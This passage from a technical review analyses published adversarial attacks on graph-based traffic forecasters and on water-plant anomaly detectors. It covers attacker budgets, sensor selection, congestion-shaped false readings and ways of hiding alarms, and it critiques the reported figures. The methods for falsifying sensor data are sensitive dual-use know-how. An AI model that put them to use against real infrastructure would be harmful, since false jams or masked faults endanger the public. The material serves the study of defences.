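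| Choice of sensors | LA, STGCN | LA, T-GCN | LA, A3T-GCN | HK, STGCN | HK, T-GCN | HK, A3T-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.06 | 1.31 | 1.86 | 14.61 | 8.74 | 20.42 |
| Greedy, by PageRank | 4.74 | 3.69 | 5.06 | 22.63 | 12.99 | 34.47 |
| Greedy, by SPSA | 5.46 | 4.36 | 12.74 | 23.34 | 12.21 | 32.86 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that forecasts for Hong Kong are more vulnerable, perhaps because traffic there changes more drastically during the day. A simpler explanation is that the same budget covers more sensors in Hong Kong. Fifty edges cover about 25 of the 179 roads there, at an average of two edges each, but only three or four sensors in Los Angeles, where the average is 14. The greedy rule probably benefits from this budget as well, since it favours sensors with few edges and can therefore attack more of them than random selection does. The units are also uncertain, because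 Zhu and colleagues give all speeds in km/h but the public Los Angeles data are in mph.

The forecasts of A3T-GCN, the attention model, changed the most in both cities. Zhu and colleagues suspect that attention strengthens the links between sensors and so helps false data spread. That is plausible, but they tested only one model with attention.

Zhu and colleagues also attacked models trained with some of the data or graph randomly omitted, a common way to make a network less dependent on any single input. Omitting sensor data, known as dropout, halved the damage to STGCN in Hong Kong, from 23.3 to 11.9 km/h, but increased the damage to A3T-GCN from 32.9 to 41.8. They recommend dropout, saying that accuracy stays high, but the accuracy of A3T-GCN in Los Angeles fell from 89% to 73%. When they omitted edges instead, the attack shifted A3T-GCN's Hong Kong forecasts by an average of 91.8 km/h.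 The average speed in that dataset is 45 km/h, so many of these forecasts must have been negative or far above any normal speed, and a simple check on the output would have caught them.

### Attacking one sensor and aiming for the opposite

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun gave their attacker full knowledge of the model but control of only one sensor. They first considered the simplest stand-in for the future speed, the latest reading. This works poorly, partly because the latest reading often differs somewhat from the future speed. A good short-term forecast is also already close to the latest reading, so trying to move the forecast away from that reading gives the attacker little indication of whether to push it up or down.

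Their solution, inverse estimation, is to pick a target and pull the forecast towards it. The target is the "opposite" of the current traffic. If the current speed at a sensor is below the average of the dataset, the target is the highest speed in the dataset, and otherwise it is the lowest. With speeds from 5 to 110 km/h and an average of 90, a road moving at 100 gets a target of 5, and a road crawling at 30 gets a target of 110. The attacker then solves

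minimise ‖F(X + ρ) − S‖ + α · Σ max(0, ρ² − ξ)

where F is the model, X the recent readings, ρ the changes and S the table of targets. The second term is a penalty for any change larger than √ξ, and it does the job that the projection does in PGD. A large α makes breaking the limit too expensive.

The target is wrong only if traffic crosses the dataset's average before the forecast time. On PeMS data from California highways, the opposite state estimated this way was off by 0.56% on average, while the latest reading differed from the future speed by 3.3%. These percentages are not quite comparable, because guessing one of two values is easier than guessing a speed. But in a direct test on STGCN with every sensor attacked, changes computed by inverse estimation also did more damage than changes computed from the latest reading.

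To find the most vulnerable sensor, Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun first compute a single fixed set of changes that harms the forecasts when applied to all sensors. They then apply only one sensor's part of it and count the forecasts that miss by more than 5 km/h. They use a genetic algorithm to choose which sensors to try. It starts with the ten sensors that have the most edges, keeps the best candidates and combines their map positions to produce new ones. On a network of 200 sensors, it found the same sensor as an exhaustive check and took 1,104 seconds instead of 1,795. The time saved hardly matters at this size but might on a much larger network.

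The main experiment covered forecasts 15 minutes ahead for those 200 sensors. The measure is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of the true speed. The table shows how much the MAPE rose relative to its normal level.

| Attack | STGCN | DCRNN | Graph WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed changes of up to 15 km/h at the most vulnerable sensor | 15.2% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
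| Random noise of similar size at the same sensor | 1.7% | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| Computed changes at the sensor with the most edges | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| FGSM at all sensors, 2 km/h | 15.4% | 15.6% | 16.2% |
| FGSM at all sensors, 3 km/h | 27.3% | 24.4% | 25.8% |

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun describe the first row as an accuracy drop of at least 15%. This is a relative increase in error, so a 15% drop would raise a MAPE of 5% to about 5.8%. The comparison with noise is more informative. Computed changes did seven to nine times as much damage as random ones at the same sensor, which fits the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues about random noise.

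The sensor with the most edges was a poor target. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest that its neighbours' correct data dilute the false reading, as happens with plain averaging.

The damage was also uneven, which the averages don't show. Between 17 and 22 of the 200 sensors had errors at least 30% above normal. On a smaller set of 100 sensors in Los Angeles, with the limit raised to 20 km/h, about 90 had errors at least 5% above normal. This seems to contradict the finding by Zhu and colleagues that a false reading affects only sensors one or two steps away in the graph. The results are easier to reconcile because a 5% rise is tiny when the normal error is small, and because Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun study models that forecast one time step ahead and use each forecast as input for the next. A forecast 15 minutes ahead takes three rounds, and each round can carry the false data further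 along the graph.

The limit is 15 km/h because speeds in both datasets often vary that much. This study has the most realistic budget of the three. However, the limit applies to each reading separately, so the attacker may raise one reading by 15 km/h and lower the next by 15 km/h. When traffic speed is steady, that would appear as a sudden drop of 30 km/h within five minutes, which is much easier to notice.

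### Surrogate labels and gradient ranking

Liu, Liu and Jiang, whose masked version of PGD was described earlier, returned to attacks on many sensors at once. Their stand-in for the future speed, which they call a surrogate label, is the model's own forecast plus a little random noise:

surrogate label = f(X) + δ, with δ between −ε/10 and ε/10

The noise is meant to vary the direction of the attack. It also provides a usable gradient at the start, when the forecast and the label would otherwise be almost identical and the loss close to zero. The attack moves the forecast away from the noisy label, so it pushes a forecast of 60 km/h down if the label is 63 and up if the label is 57. The noise therefore helps determine whether the attack produces a false jam or a false clear road, and an attacker who wants a particular one needs a fixed target instead.

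The attack then has two stages. The first ranks the sensors:

1. Predict the latest readings from earlier ones, so that the calculation can start before they arrive.
2. Run PGD on all sensors against the surrogate label.
3. Average the gradient over a batch of 64 input windows and set negative values to zero.
4. Combine the values for each sensor into one score, and select the 10% of sensors with the highest scores.

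In the second stage, the attacker runs PGD again with changes only at the selected sensors and adds the resulting changes to the real readings.

The ranking sets negative gradients to zero, so it ignores sensors that are useful only if the attacker lowers their readings. PGD can exploit a negative gradient just as well as a positive one, because lowering the reading would increase the loss. The selected sensors can also change over time, which Liu, Liu and Jiang regard as a strength. But an attacker who has to break into roadside equipment cannot switch to a different 10% of the sensors every few minutes. Over a day, the attacker might need access to many more than 10% of the sensors.

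The budget per reading was also large, since an ε of 0.5 (half the speed range, or 40 mph if speeds run up to 80) is enough to make an open road look jammed. The projection, as printed, keeps each false reading within ε of the true one but not within the valid range, so it could allow a negative speed.

### Results on the Bay Area and Los Angeles data

The main target was Graph WaveNet. On PEMS-BAY, the attack raised its MAE for forecasts one hour ahead from 1.975 to 6.133 mph. The table adds the other knowledge settings and three more models, all on PEMS-BAY. These models are STGCN, ASTGCN (a graph network with attention) and MTGNN (which learns its own graph). For each of the three, the table shows the stronger of two attack variants, one based on PGD and the other on PGD with momentum.

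| Model and attacker's knowledge | MAE without attack | MAE, ranked sensors | MAE, random sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, future unknown | 1.98 | 6.13 | 5.90 |
| Graph WaveNet, future known | 2.03 | 6.47 | 6.15 |
| Graph WaveNet, model unknown | 1.98 | 4.56 | 4.24 |
| STGCN, future unknown | 2.83 | 10.26 | 6.05 |
| ASTGCN, future unknown | 2.36 | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| MTGNN, future unknown | 2.15 | 16.03 | 5.77 |

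Not knowing the future speeds weakened the attack only slightly. An attacker with the true future speeds raised the MAE by 4.44 mph, while one who relied on the surrogate label raised it by 4.16 mph. Hiding the model weakened the attack more. In the black-box setting, Liu, Liu and Jiang computed the changes on a surrogate model called STAWNET, and the MAE of Graph WaveNet rose by 2.59 mph, about 62% of the increase with access to the model. STAWNET combines attention with the same type of time convolution as Graph WaveNet, so a less similar surrogate might have produced a weaker attack.

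The abstract reports a performance degradation of up to 67.8%, a figure that understates the damage. It comes from dividing the increase by the error under attack:

(6.133 − 1.975) / 6.133 = 67.8%

Most readers would expect the increase to be divided by the original error. That gives 211%, meaning the error roughly tripled. On the scale that Liu, Liu and Jiang use, an error ten times the original would count as a degradation of only 90%.

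On METR-LA, the same attack had a much smaller effect, raising the MAE from 6.35 to at most 7.94 mph, an increase of at most 25%. This result is hard to interpret because the model was already performing badly before the attack. Wu and colleagues reported an MAE of only 3.53 for Graph WaveNet on this dataset at the same range. The method for ranking sensors did not help much here either, since plain PGD on the sensors with the most edges raised the MAE to 7.90.

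The network-wide average does not show how much of the damage spread to sensors outside the attacker's control. An attacker with 10% of the Bay Area network controls 32 of its 325 sensors. If the attack had affected only their forecasts, their errors would have had to grow by 42 mph on average to triple the network-wide error. That is about the size of the permitted changes to the readings, so in principle almost all of the increase could come from sensors whose own data were false. Liu, Liu and Jiang give one example that suggests some spread. During a morning peak, accuracy fell by 60% at the controlled sensors and by up to 47% at neighbouring ones. If they calculated these figures in the same way as the headline figure, errors grew to about 2.5 times their normal size at the controlled sensors and up to about 1.9 times at the neighbouring ones.

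The relative increase in error was larger for short-range forecasts. At five minutes ahead, the MAE on PEMS-BAY more than quadrupled, from 0.95 to 3.95 mph. Liu, Liu and Jiang suggest that the surrogate label is better at short range because the forecast it relies on is more accurate.

### How much the choice of sensors matters

If most of the risk came from a few sensors, an operator could protect those and worry less about the rest. The evidence for this is mixed. On Graph WaveNet, attacking randomly chosen sensors increased the error 94% as much as attacking ranked sensors (an MAE of 5.90 against 6.13). How the attacker computed the changes mattered more. When Liu, Liu and Jiang attacked the ranked sensors with ordinary PGD, the MAE reached only 4.60.

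The results for MTGNN appear different, with an MAE of 16.03 for ranked sensors and 5.77 for random ones. But the random sensors received the ordinary version of the attack, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing sensors by rank. The STGCN comparison has the same problem. However, ordinary PGD on the STGCN sensors with the highest PageRank reached 9.61, close to the full method's 10.26, so the choice of sensors probably did matter for that model. For ASTGCN, the choice of sensors made almost no difference.

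The number of sensors the attacker controls may explain part of this pattern. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun found that attacking a single sensor did about three times as much damage at the most vulnerable location as at the one with the most edges. Liu, Liu and Jiang found that the advantage of their method shrank as the attacker gained more sensors. A random sample is likely to include some influential sensors if it is large, but probably not if it is a single sensor.

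A later test suggests that gradients do not reliably identify the best sensors to attack, even when the attack is limited to a handful. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways to choose five sensors and measured the error at those sensors rather than across the network. On Graph WaveNet, attacking random sensors caused slightly larger errors than attacking those ranked by gradient, at 8.4 against 8.2 mph in Los Angeles and 7.0 against 6.3 mph in the Bay Area. On STGCN in Los Angeles, the ranked sensors produced the larger error, at 38.3 against 29.7 mph. A defence that guards only the sensors with the largest gradients would therefore leave many others open to attack.

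### Later models and the limits of recorded data

The forecasters in these three studies date from 2017 to 2020, so the results are best read as describing that generation of models. Later work has mostly kept to the same generation or the same assumptions. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2023) again lets the attacker alter a share of all sensors within a fixed limit, this time to train more robust models. Zhang's July 2026 retest covers five forecasters published between 2018 and 2020. It mentions newer designs, such as PDFormer (2023) and UniST (2024), but does not attack them.

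Researchers have also attacked newer, larger forecasting models trained on time series from many fields. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, tested six of them, including TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos, on data that included transport. They used each model's own forecast in place of the true future values, much as Liu, Liu and Jiang had done, and found all six vulnerable to small changes. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) reports similar weaknesses in TimeGPT and in forecasters built on language models such as GPT-4, where computed changes did far more damage than noise of similar strength. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues forecast one series at a time, without a sensor graph, so they did not test whether false data still spread from sensor to sensor in recent traffic models.

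Recorded data let researchers measure how sensitive a model is, because they can run the same hour of traffic with and without the false readings and attribute any difference in the forecasts to the attack. Harm is harder to measure this way, because a false forecast of congestion could send drivers onto another road and change the real speeds, while the recorded speeds would stay the same. The simulated attackers also had advantages that a real one might lack. They could see the data from every sensor, and their false readings went straight into the model, whereas a traffic centre might first discard implausible values.

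In another respect, the simulations may understate the risk, because they show only what one particular attack achieved, unlike Theorem 1. Liu, Liu and Jiang ran PGD for only five steps of 0.1, which reaches their limit of 0.5 only if every step goes in the same direction. In Zhang's tests on a few chosen roads, the damage kept growing until somewhere between 20 and 40 steps.

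## Simulated attacks on the forecast for one road

An attacker who wants to send drivers away from one road doesn't need to degrade the forecast for a whole city. Zhang argues in the July 2026 preprint that such local attacks are the more practical threat, and that earlier tests therefore assumed the wrong kind of attacker. The preprint has a single author and hasn't been peer reviewed, so its figures still need independent confirmation.

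### Five assumptions about the attacker

Zhang's attacker differs from the one in most earlier studies in five ways:

1. The attacker knows little about the model and has to work without its weights.
2. The attacker controls only a few sensors. In the main tests the target is a corridor of five connected sensors, while 10% of the Bay Area network would be 32.
3. The attacker sees the readings of only some sensors and has to estimate the rest.
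4. The aim is local, such as a wrong arrival time or an unnecessary detour on one route, while forecasts elsewhere stay normal.
5. The false readings have to be ones that a working sensor could plausibly report. Most earlier studies used a norm instead, which limits only the size of the change.

Other researchers had already made the first two assumptions. Zhu and colleagues attacked models without access to their weights, and Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun changed the readings of a single sensor.

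Targeting the forecast for one road is a bigger departure from earlier work. Zhu and colleagues rejected this aim because the attacks they knew of altered every node in a graph to change the output for one, which is impractical on a road network. They instead altered a few sensors to degrade the whole forecast. They did not discuss altering a few sensors to degrade the forecast for only a few locations, although two of their scenarios fit that description. In one, hackers falsify data from roadside units to speed up one group of vehicles at the expense of others. In the other, ride-hailing drivers misreport their positions and speeds to get more orders and emptier roads. The network-wide aim has persisted. *Alleviating Performance Disparity in Adversarial Spatiotemporal Graph Learning Under Zero-Inflated Distribution* (2025) still defines the attack as maximising the total error within a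 norm limit while altering a fixed share of the sensors.

Zhang's attacker sees only some of the readings and estimates the rest from the graph, for example by Laplacian interpolation, which makes each unknown value the average of its neighbours. If sensors 1 and 4 on the five-sensor line report 60 and 30 mph, the estimates for sensors 2 and 3 are 50 and 40. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) also assumes that the attacker sees only part of the data, in this case for an attack on traffic lights. The attacker sees 4 of the 16 numbers that the controller receives (the queues and waiting times in two lanes of one approach), along with the signals that the lights show, and trains a surrogate model on these.

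### Why a norm is a poor guide to plausibility

A norm can allow sudden jumps that a traffic engineer would reject at a glance, as in the single-sensor attack described earlier. It can also rule out plausible readings. If traffic is flowing steadily at 60 mph and an attack may change each reading by at most 15 mph, the false readings 60, 55, 50, 45, 40, 35, 30 break the limit but look like an ordinary jam building up.

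Researchers have reached the same conclusion in other sensor networks. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes two attacks of this type. One limits PGD to physically consistent changes, because detectors reject data that violate the relationships between sensors. The other learns which combinations of readings are possible and spreads its changes along the graph to match. The paper also notes that nobody has measured how much a hard physical law would restrict the attacker. On a road, such a law might be that the number of cars entering a stretch must equal the number leaving it plus the number still on it.

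### The congestion-shaped attack

Zhang's main attack imitates a traffic jam. It searches for false readings in 40 steps, balancing four weighted terms:

- **Pull towards a false jam.** This term rewards changes that make the corridor look congested. The attacks by Liu, Liu and Jiang pushed the forecast away from an estimate of the right answer, in whichever direction raised the error. Here the attacker chooses the direction in advance.
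- **Sparsity.** This term penalises changes, so that the attacker leaves a reading alone unless altering it helps enough.
- **Agreement with neighbours.** This term penalises readings that don't fit those at nearby sensors. If all five sensors on the line report 60 mph and the attacker lowers only sensor 3 to 30, there is a gap of 30 mph on each side of it. If the five sensors report 50, 40, 30, 40 and 50 instead, no gap between them is larger than 10. With a penalty equal to the square of each gap, the total falls from 1,800 to 400.
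- **Smoothness in time.** This term penalises sudden jumps. A drop of 30 mph in one step would cost 900 on the same scale, while six drops of 5 mph would cost 150.

An attack becomes less sparse when its false readings have to agree with those of neighbouring sensors. The smoother jam in the example requires false readings at five sensors instead of one. In Zhang's tests, the attack changes the readings of the five corridor sensors and of the sensors one step away from them, which fits poorly with the assumption that the attacker controls only a few sensors. In a graph as dense as the one Zhu and colleagues used for Los Angeles, where a sensor has 14 neighbours on average, the surrounding sensors could easily outnumber those in the corridor.

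A large enough gain on the first term can also outweigh the other three, which discourage implausible readings but don't forbid them. Zhang trained a detector, VetTraffic, that can usually tell the false slowdowns from real ones.

### Errors on a five-sensor corridor

Zhang tested five forecasters on the METR-LA, PEMS-BAY and PeMS-D4 datasets. The 307 sensors in PeMS-D4 count vehicles instead of measuring speed. Three of the forecasters, Graph WaveNet, STGCN and DCRNN, also appeared in the earlier attacks. The other two, STTN and STAGGCN, apply attention across space and time. All five receive twelve readings per sensor and forecast the next twelve.

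The table shows the MAE on the targeted corridor with no attack, under a norm-bounded attack (PGD with 30 steps and ε = 0.5), and under the congestion-shaped attack. None of the models has a defence.

| Model | METR-LA (mph) | PEMS-BAY (mph) | PeMS-D4 (vehicles per 5 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 / 8.8 / 30.5 | 1.9 / 6.1 / 41.1 | 6.2 / 28.4 / 61.5 |
| STGCN | 5.9 / 27.0 / 29.7 | 2.1 / 8.2 / 47.3 | 7.1 / 90.5 / 64.8 |
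| DCRNN | 3.8 / 26.4 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 29.0 / 56.5 | 6.2 / 152.7 / 102.5 |
| STTN | 4.7 / 10.3 / 29.3 | 2.1 / 5.5 / 40.2 | 6.5 / 35.6 / 36.9 |
| STAGGCN | 6.5 / 14.4 / 105.0 | 2.1 / 6.7 / 76.4 | 6.3 / 85.1 / 137.2 |

The norm-bounded attack at least doubled the error in every case. The error rose from 4.0 to 8.8 mph for Graph WaveNet in Los Angeles, and from 2.0 to 29.0 mph for DCRNN in the Bay Area. The congestion-shaped attack, which Zhang calls the stronger of the two, usually did far more damage. It was stronger in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, all except STGCN and DCRNN on PeMS-D4. Liu, Zhang and Liu's approach of training on norm-bounded attacks gave little protection against the congestion-shaped attack in most cases.

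The congestion-shaped attack does more damage, but it can use more sensors and runs for ten more steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imitating a jam. The most vulnerable model depends on the attack. Zhang singles out DCRNN, which had the largest increase under the norm-bounded attack on all three datasets, but STAGGCN had the largest errors on all three under the congestion-shaped attack.

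Some of these errors are so large that a simple range check would catch them. If real speeds run from 0 to 80 mph, a forecast that is off by 105 mph must be either negative or at least 105 mph. The 41.1 mph error for Graph WaveNet is more worrying, because it could turn a forecast of 65 mph into one of about 24 mph, which would look like an ordinary traffic jam.

Both attacks are direct, since they falsify the readings of the road whose forecast they aim to spoil. Any useful forecaster will predict congestion if its sensors report congestion, so part of the damage would occur without any adversarial calculation. Zhang's tables don't compare the attacks with a crude false jam, such as a steady 30 mph at all five sensors. One freeway example suggests that the models amplify false data, since readings about 10 mph too low reduced the forecast by 37 mph. The results don't show whether an attacker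 could spoil a road's forecast without falsifying that road's own readings.

### How much the network-wide error moves

Zhang reports that the network-wide error "barely moves" while the error on the corridor rises several-fold. If this is right, an operator who watches only the average would miss the attack, and earlier studies that reported only the average could have missed this kind of damage. The tables of attack results list errors for the corridor alone, but the effect on the average is easy to work out:

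rise in network average = (sensors affected × rise at each) / all sensors

For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, the norm-bounded attack adds 4.2 mph to the forecast error at each of five sensors. This raises the average error across all 325 sensors by 0.06 mph. Liu, Liu and Jiang report a normal network-wide error of 1.98 mph for this model one hour ahead. The rise is therefore about 3%, and the claim holds.

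The congestion-shaped attack adds 39 mph of error at each of the five sensors, which visibly raises the average error, by 0.6 mph or about 30%. That figure counts only the corridor, and forecasts at the surrounding sensors probably get worse too, because the attack also falsifies their readings. For STAGGCN in Los Angeles, an extra 98.5 mph of error at each of five sensors would raise the average over 207 sensors by 2.4 mph. The claim is therefore fair for a mild attack on a large network but not for the strongest results in the table. Even a norm-bounded attack can be visible. For DCRNN, an extra 27 mph of error at each sensor on the Bay Area corridor adds 0.4 mph to the average, or about a fifth of its normal error.

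An operator might not notice that the forecast is false. Researchers can compare it with the true speeds in a recorded dataset, but an operator has only the later readings from the same sensors. While the attack continues, those readings also indicate a jam, so the forecast may look accurate.

The arithmetic still supports Zhang's broader criticism of network-wide scores. Liu, Liu and Jiang report a "local MAE" alongside the usual MAE, but it averages the change in the forecast over all sensors, so it also dilutes the damage on one road. Separate figures for the target and for the rest of the network are more informative.

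Weather researchers had already used such figures before Zhang's preprint. In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) attacked forecasts for ten US cities, one at a time. One of their two models was CLCRN, a graph forecaster, which they ran on 1,320 points across North America. For temperature, the attack aimed to make the chosen city's forecast 9 to 10 degrees too high or too low. FABLE came slightly closer to this target than ordinary PGD did, with a remaining error of 0.37 against 0.41 on a standardised scale. Its total unwanted change elsewhere was 1.3, compared with 9.7 for PGD. For rainfall, FABLE got no closer to its target than random noise did (69.4 against 69.0).

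To keep the altered data plausible, FABLE splits the weather data into broad patterns and fine detail and makes most of its changes in the fine detail. Each reading therefore stays about as similar as before to nearby readings and to those from previous days. Zhang's attack instead penalises abrupt changes. Deng and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and let it change the data at every point on the map, so their results show that an attacker can target a local forecast, but not that altering a few sensors is enough.

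### Attacks without access to the model

The large errors under the congestion-shaped attack come from white-box tests, although Zhang assumes the attacker knows little about the model. Zhang used white-box tests to make the comparison of defences conservative, which is reasonable for that purpose. The errors are probably larger than the assumed attacker could cause.

Zhang also tested an attacker without access to the model by computing the false readings on one forecaster and feeding them to another, for every pairing of the five models on each of the three datasets. The false readings increased the error on the corridor in all 60 pairings of different models, though by less than white-box attacks did. The effect was largest on DCRNN and on PeMS-D4. An attacker who interpolated unseen readings did about as well as one who saw every sensor. The transfer between models agrees with the earlier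 result of Liu, Liu and Jiang, whose attack kept about 62% of its effect when they computed it on a surrogate.

Zhang also varied the attacker's resources in about 400 configurations on METR-LA. The damage rose with ε and then levelled off, and it grew with the share of sensors that the attacker could see. Zhang concludes that access to sensors matters more than access to the model, so keeping the model secret is a weak defence. The transfer results support the claim about secrecy. The claim about sensor access assumes that the attacker can get false values into the data, which needs to be tested on sensor hardware.

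### Which five sensors to attack

Besides the random and gradient-ranked sensors mentioned earlier, Zhang's comparison included a connected corridor and the five sensors with the most edges. The table shows the MAE in mph at the chosen sensors.

| Model and dataset | Random | Corridor | Largest gradients | Most edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet, METR-LA | 8.4 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Graph WaveNet, PEMS-BAY | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
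| STGCN, METR-LA | 29.7 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 40.2 |
| STGCN, PEMS-BAY | 12.0 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 13.4 |

Choosing sensors by their number of edges gave the largest error in three of the four cases, and it requires only a map of the network. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun found instead that the sensor with the most edges was a poor target, but they measured the damage to the whole network from one false sensor, while Zhang measured the damage at the attacked sensors.

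The comparison is also of limited use to the attacker that Zhang describes. Each method attacks a different set of sensors and measures the error at those same sensors, so the comparison shows which forecasts are easiest to spoil. But an attacker who has already chosen a road needs to know which sensors most affect the forecast there.

The figures also vary between sets of results by more than the methods differ from each other. For STGCN on METR-LA, the error on an attacked corridor is 38.3 mph here but 27.0 mph in the main norm-bounded results. For the same model on PEMS-BAY, it is 12.0 mph here and 8.2 mph there. The two sets of results may cover different corridors. If so, the risk differs considerably from road to road, and results for one corridor are a poor guide to another.

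## Simulated attacks on anomaly detectors in water and air-quality networks

Simulated attacks on anomaly detectors suggest that an attacker can corrupt the output for one sensor by falsifying only the readings of others, a possibility the traffic studies left open. The attacker wants to hide a real fault or raise a false alarm, and the target sensor may be too well protected to tamper with.

### How the Graph Deviation Network raises an alarm

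Most of these studies attack the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), which Deng and Hooi (2021), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, designed for systems where nobody has mapped which sensors depend on each other. It trains on normal data only and works as follows:

1. Each sensor gets an embedding, a list of 64 or 128 numbers that the model adjusts during training. Sensors that behave alike end up with similar embeddings.
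2. The model compares the embeddings of all pairs of sensors and links each sensor to the k most similar ones. Deng and Hooi set k to 15 for a plant with 51 sensors and to 30 for one with 127.
3. For each sensor, an attention mechanism computes a weighted sum of the last five readings from that sensor and its neighbours. The weights add up to 1 and depend on the embeddings and on the readings themselves.
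4. Further layers turn these sums into a forecast of the next reading at every sensor.
5. The model compares each forecast with the actual reading and converts the gap into a score.

The score for sensor i at time t is

aᵢ(t) = (|sᵢ(t) − ŝᵢ(t)| − median) / IQR

Here sᵢ is the actual reading and ŝᵢ the forecast. The median is the typical gap between the two at that sensor, and the interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the middle half of its gaps. Dividing by the IQR puts a water level and a flow rate on the same scale. GDN takes the highest score among all sensors, smooths it over time and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, which is the highest score in a validation set.

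In Deng and Hooi's printed equation for step 4, the final layers receive the sums for all sensors at once, so a false reading from one sensor can affect the forecast for another that is not its neighbour in the learned graph.

Deng and Hooi tested GDN on data from two water systems built for research. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a small working treatment plant in Singapore with 25 sensors and 26 actuators, such as pumps and valves, and GDN treats all 51 as sensors. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operators ran the plant normally for seven days and then staged 36 attacks over four days. In one, they falsified the readings of the level sensor LIT-101 and switched off a pump to make a tank overflow. Water Distribution (WADI) is a network of pipes with 127 sensors and actuators. The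 anomalies in both datasets are attacks, so an attacker who hides one from the detector is using a second attack to conceal the first.

Deng and Hooi report an F1-score for GDN of 0.81 on SWaT and 0.57 on WADI. Nearly all of GDN's alarms were correct, but even without adversarial perturbations it missed 32% of the anomalous time steps on SWaT and 60% on WADI.

### How a false reading at one sensor changes the alarm at another

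Suppose GDN forecasts the water level in a tank as a weighted sum of the last readings from the level sensor (weight 0.5) and two flow sensors (weights 0.3 and 0.2). All three read 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the forecast is 0.50. The median gap and the IQR at the level sensor are both 0.01, and the threshold is 20.

| Situation | Forecast | Actual level | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
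| Normal operation | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1 | No |
| Fault | 0.50 | 0.75 | 24 | Yes |
| Fault, both flow readings raised by 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 19 | No |
| No fault, both flow readings raised by 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 4 | No |
| No fault, flow readings falsified to suggest a trend | 0.75 | 0.50 | 24 | Yes |

In the third row, the attacker hides the fault by moving the forecast towards the faulty level. This works because the fault was only just above the threshold. The same change is far too small to cause a false alarm in the fourth row.

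The last row uses the trend-following weights from the earlier road example, 3 for the latest flow reading and −2 for the one before. The attacker raises the latest reading at both flow sensors by 0.1 and lowers the previous one by 0.1. Each flow term then rises by 0.5, which moves the forecast by 0.25 and triggers the alarm, even though the level sensor's readings are all correct.

False alarms are easier to cause at sensors with very predictable readings. If the median gap and the IQR were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the small change in the fourth row would produce a score of 49.

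One of the staged attacks on WADI had a similar effect, although nobody designed it to fool a neural network. The operators falsified a flow sensor's readings but kept them within the normal range. GDN predicted that the status of a nearby valve would change along with the flow. The valve did not move, so it received the highest anomaly score even though its data were correct. An operator might have inspected the valve first, but the attention weights did identify the flow sensor as one of the valve's most closely related neighbours. The case also shows that a false reading can set off the alarm by disagreeing with correct data elsewhere, which makes it harder for attackers to avoid detection.

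### Direct attacks on graph detectors

In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked three detectors by altering all of their input. Only one, MTAD-GAT, is a graph model. It applies attention once across sensors and once across time steps, and it forecasts the next readings and reconstructs the current ones. The data came from a Mars rover (MSL), a soil-moisture satellite (SMAP) and computer servers (SMD), so the results provide little evidence about water plants.

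Tariq and colleagues scaled the data to a standard deviation of 1 and set ε to 0.1, so no reading moved by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. The table shows the F1-score of MTAD-GAT under PGD with 40 steps.

| Dataset | No attack | Model known | Model unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.950 | 0.687 | 0.727 |
| SMAP | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| SMD | 0.999 | 0.665 | 0.749 |

When the model was unknown, Tariq and colleagues computed the changes on a simpler GNN, and the attack still had 66% to 85% of its full effect. On MSL, many of the new errors were false alarms. They say in their abstract that performance dropped "to as low as 0%", but the lowest F1-score they list for the graph model is 0.665.

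Changing a few sensors can be enough to switch off an alarm. *Counterfactual Explanation for Anomaly Detection using Graph Neural Network* (Shi, Srinivasan and Pashami, 2025) aims to explain GDN's alarms to operators by finding the smallest change that would make an anomaly look normal. An attacker with full knowledge of the model would do the same calculation. Changing the two sensors with the highest anomaly scores and one of their neighbours in the graph cancelled 97% of the alarms on SWaT and 57% on WADI, with typical changes below 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1.

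Changing only the sensor with the highest score cancelled 42% of the SWaT alarms. Also changing one of its neighbours raised this to 96%, but changing the sensor with the second-highest score instead of the neighbour worked about as well, at 97%. On WADI, changing only the top sensor cancelled 41% of the alarms. Also changing a neighbour made no difference, while also changing the sensor with the second-highest score raised the share to 58%. These are direct attacks, since they alter the sensors that caused the alarm.

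### BETA, an attack that leaves the target untouched

Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, a preprint that they later revised, assume that the operator has secured the target sensor but not the others. Their attack, BETA, may alter up to B other sensors. In the main tests B is 5 and ε is 0.1. If the readings run from 0 to 1, as is usual for GDN, a false reading can be off by a tenth of the sensor's range. BETA has four stages:

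1. **Train a surrogate.** The attacker knows the learned graph but not the detector's weights or architecture. By querying the detector, the attacker collects examples of recent readings together with the resulting verdict on the target (normal or anomalous), and trains a surrogate model on them.
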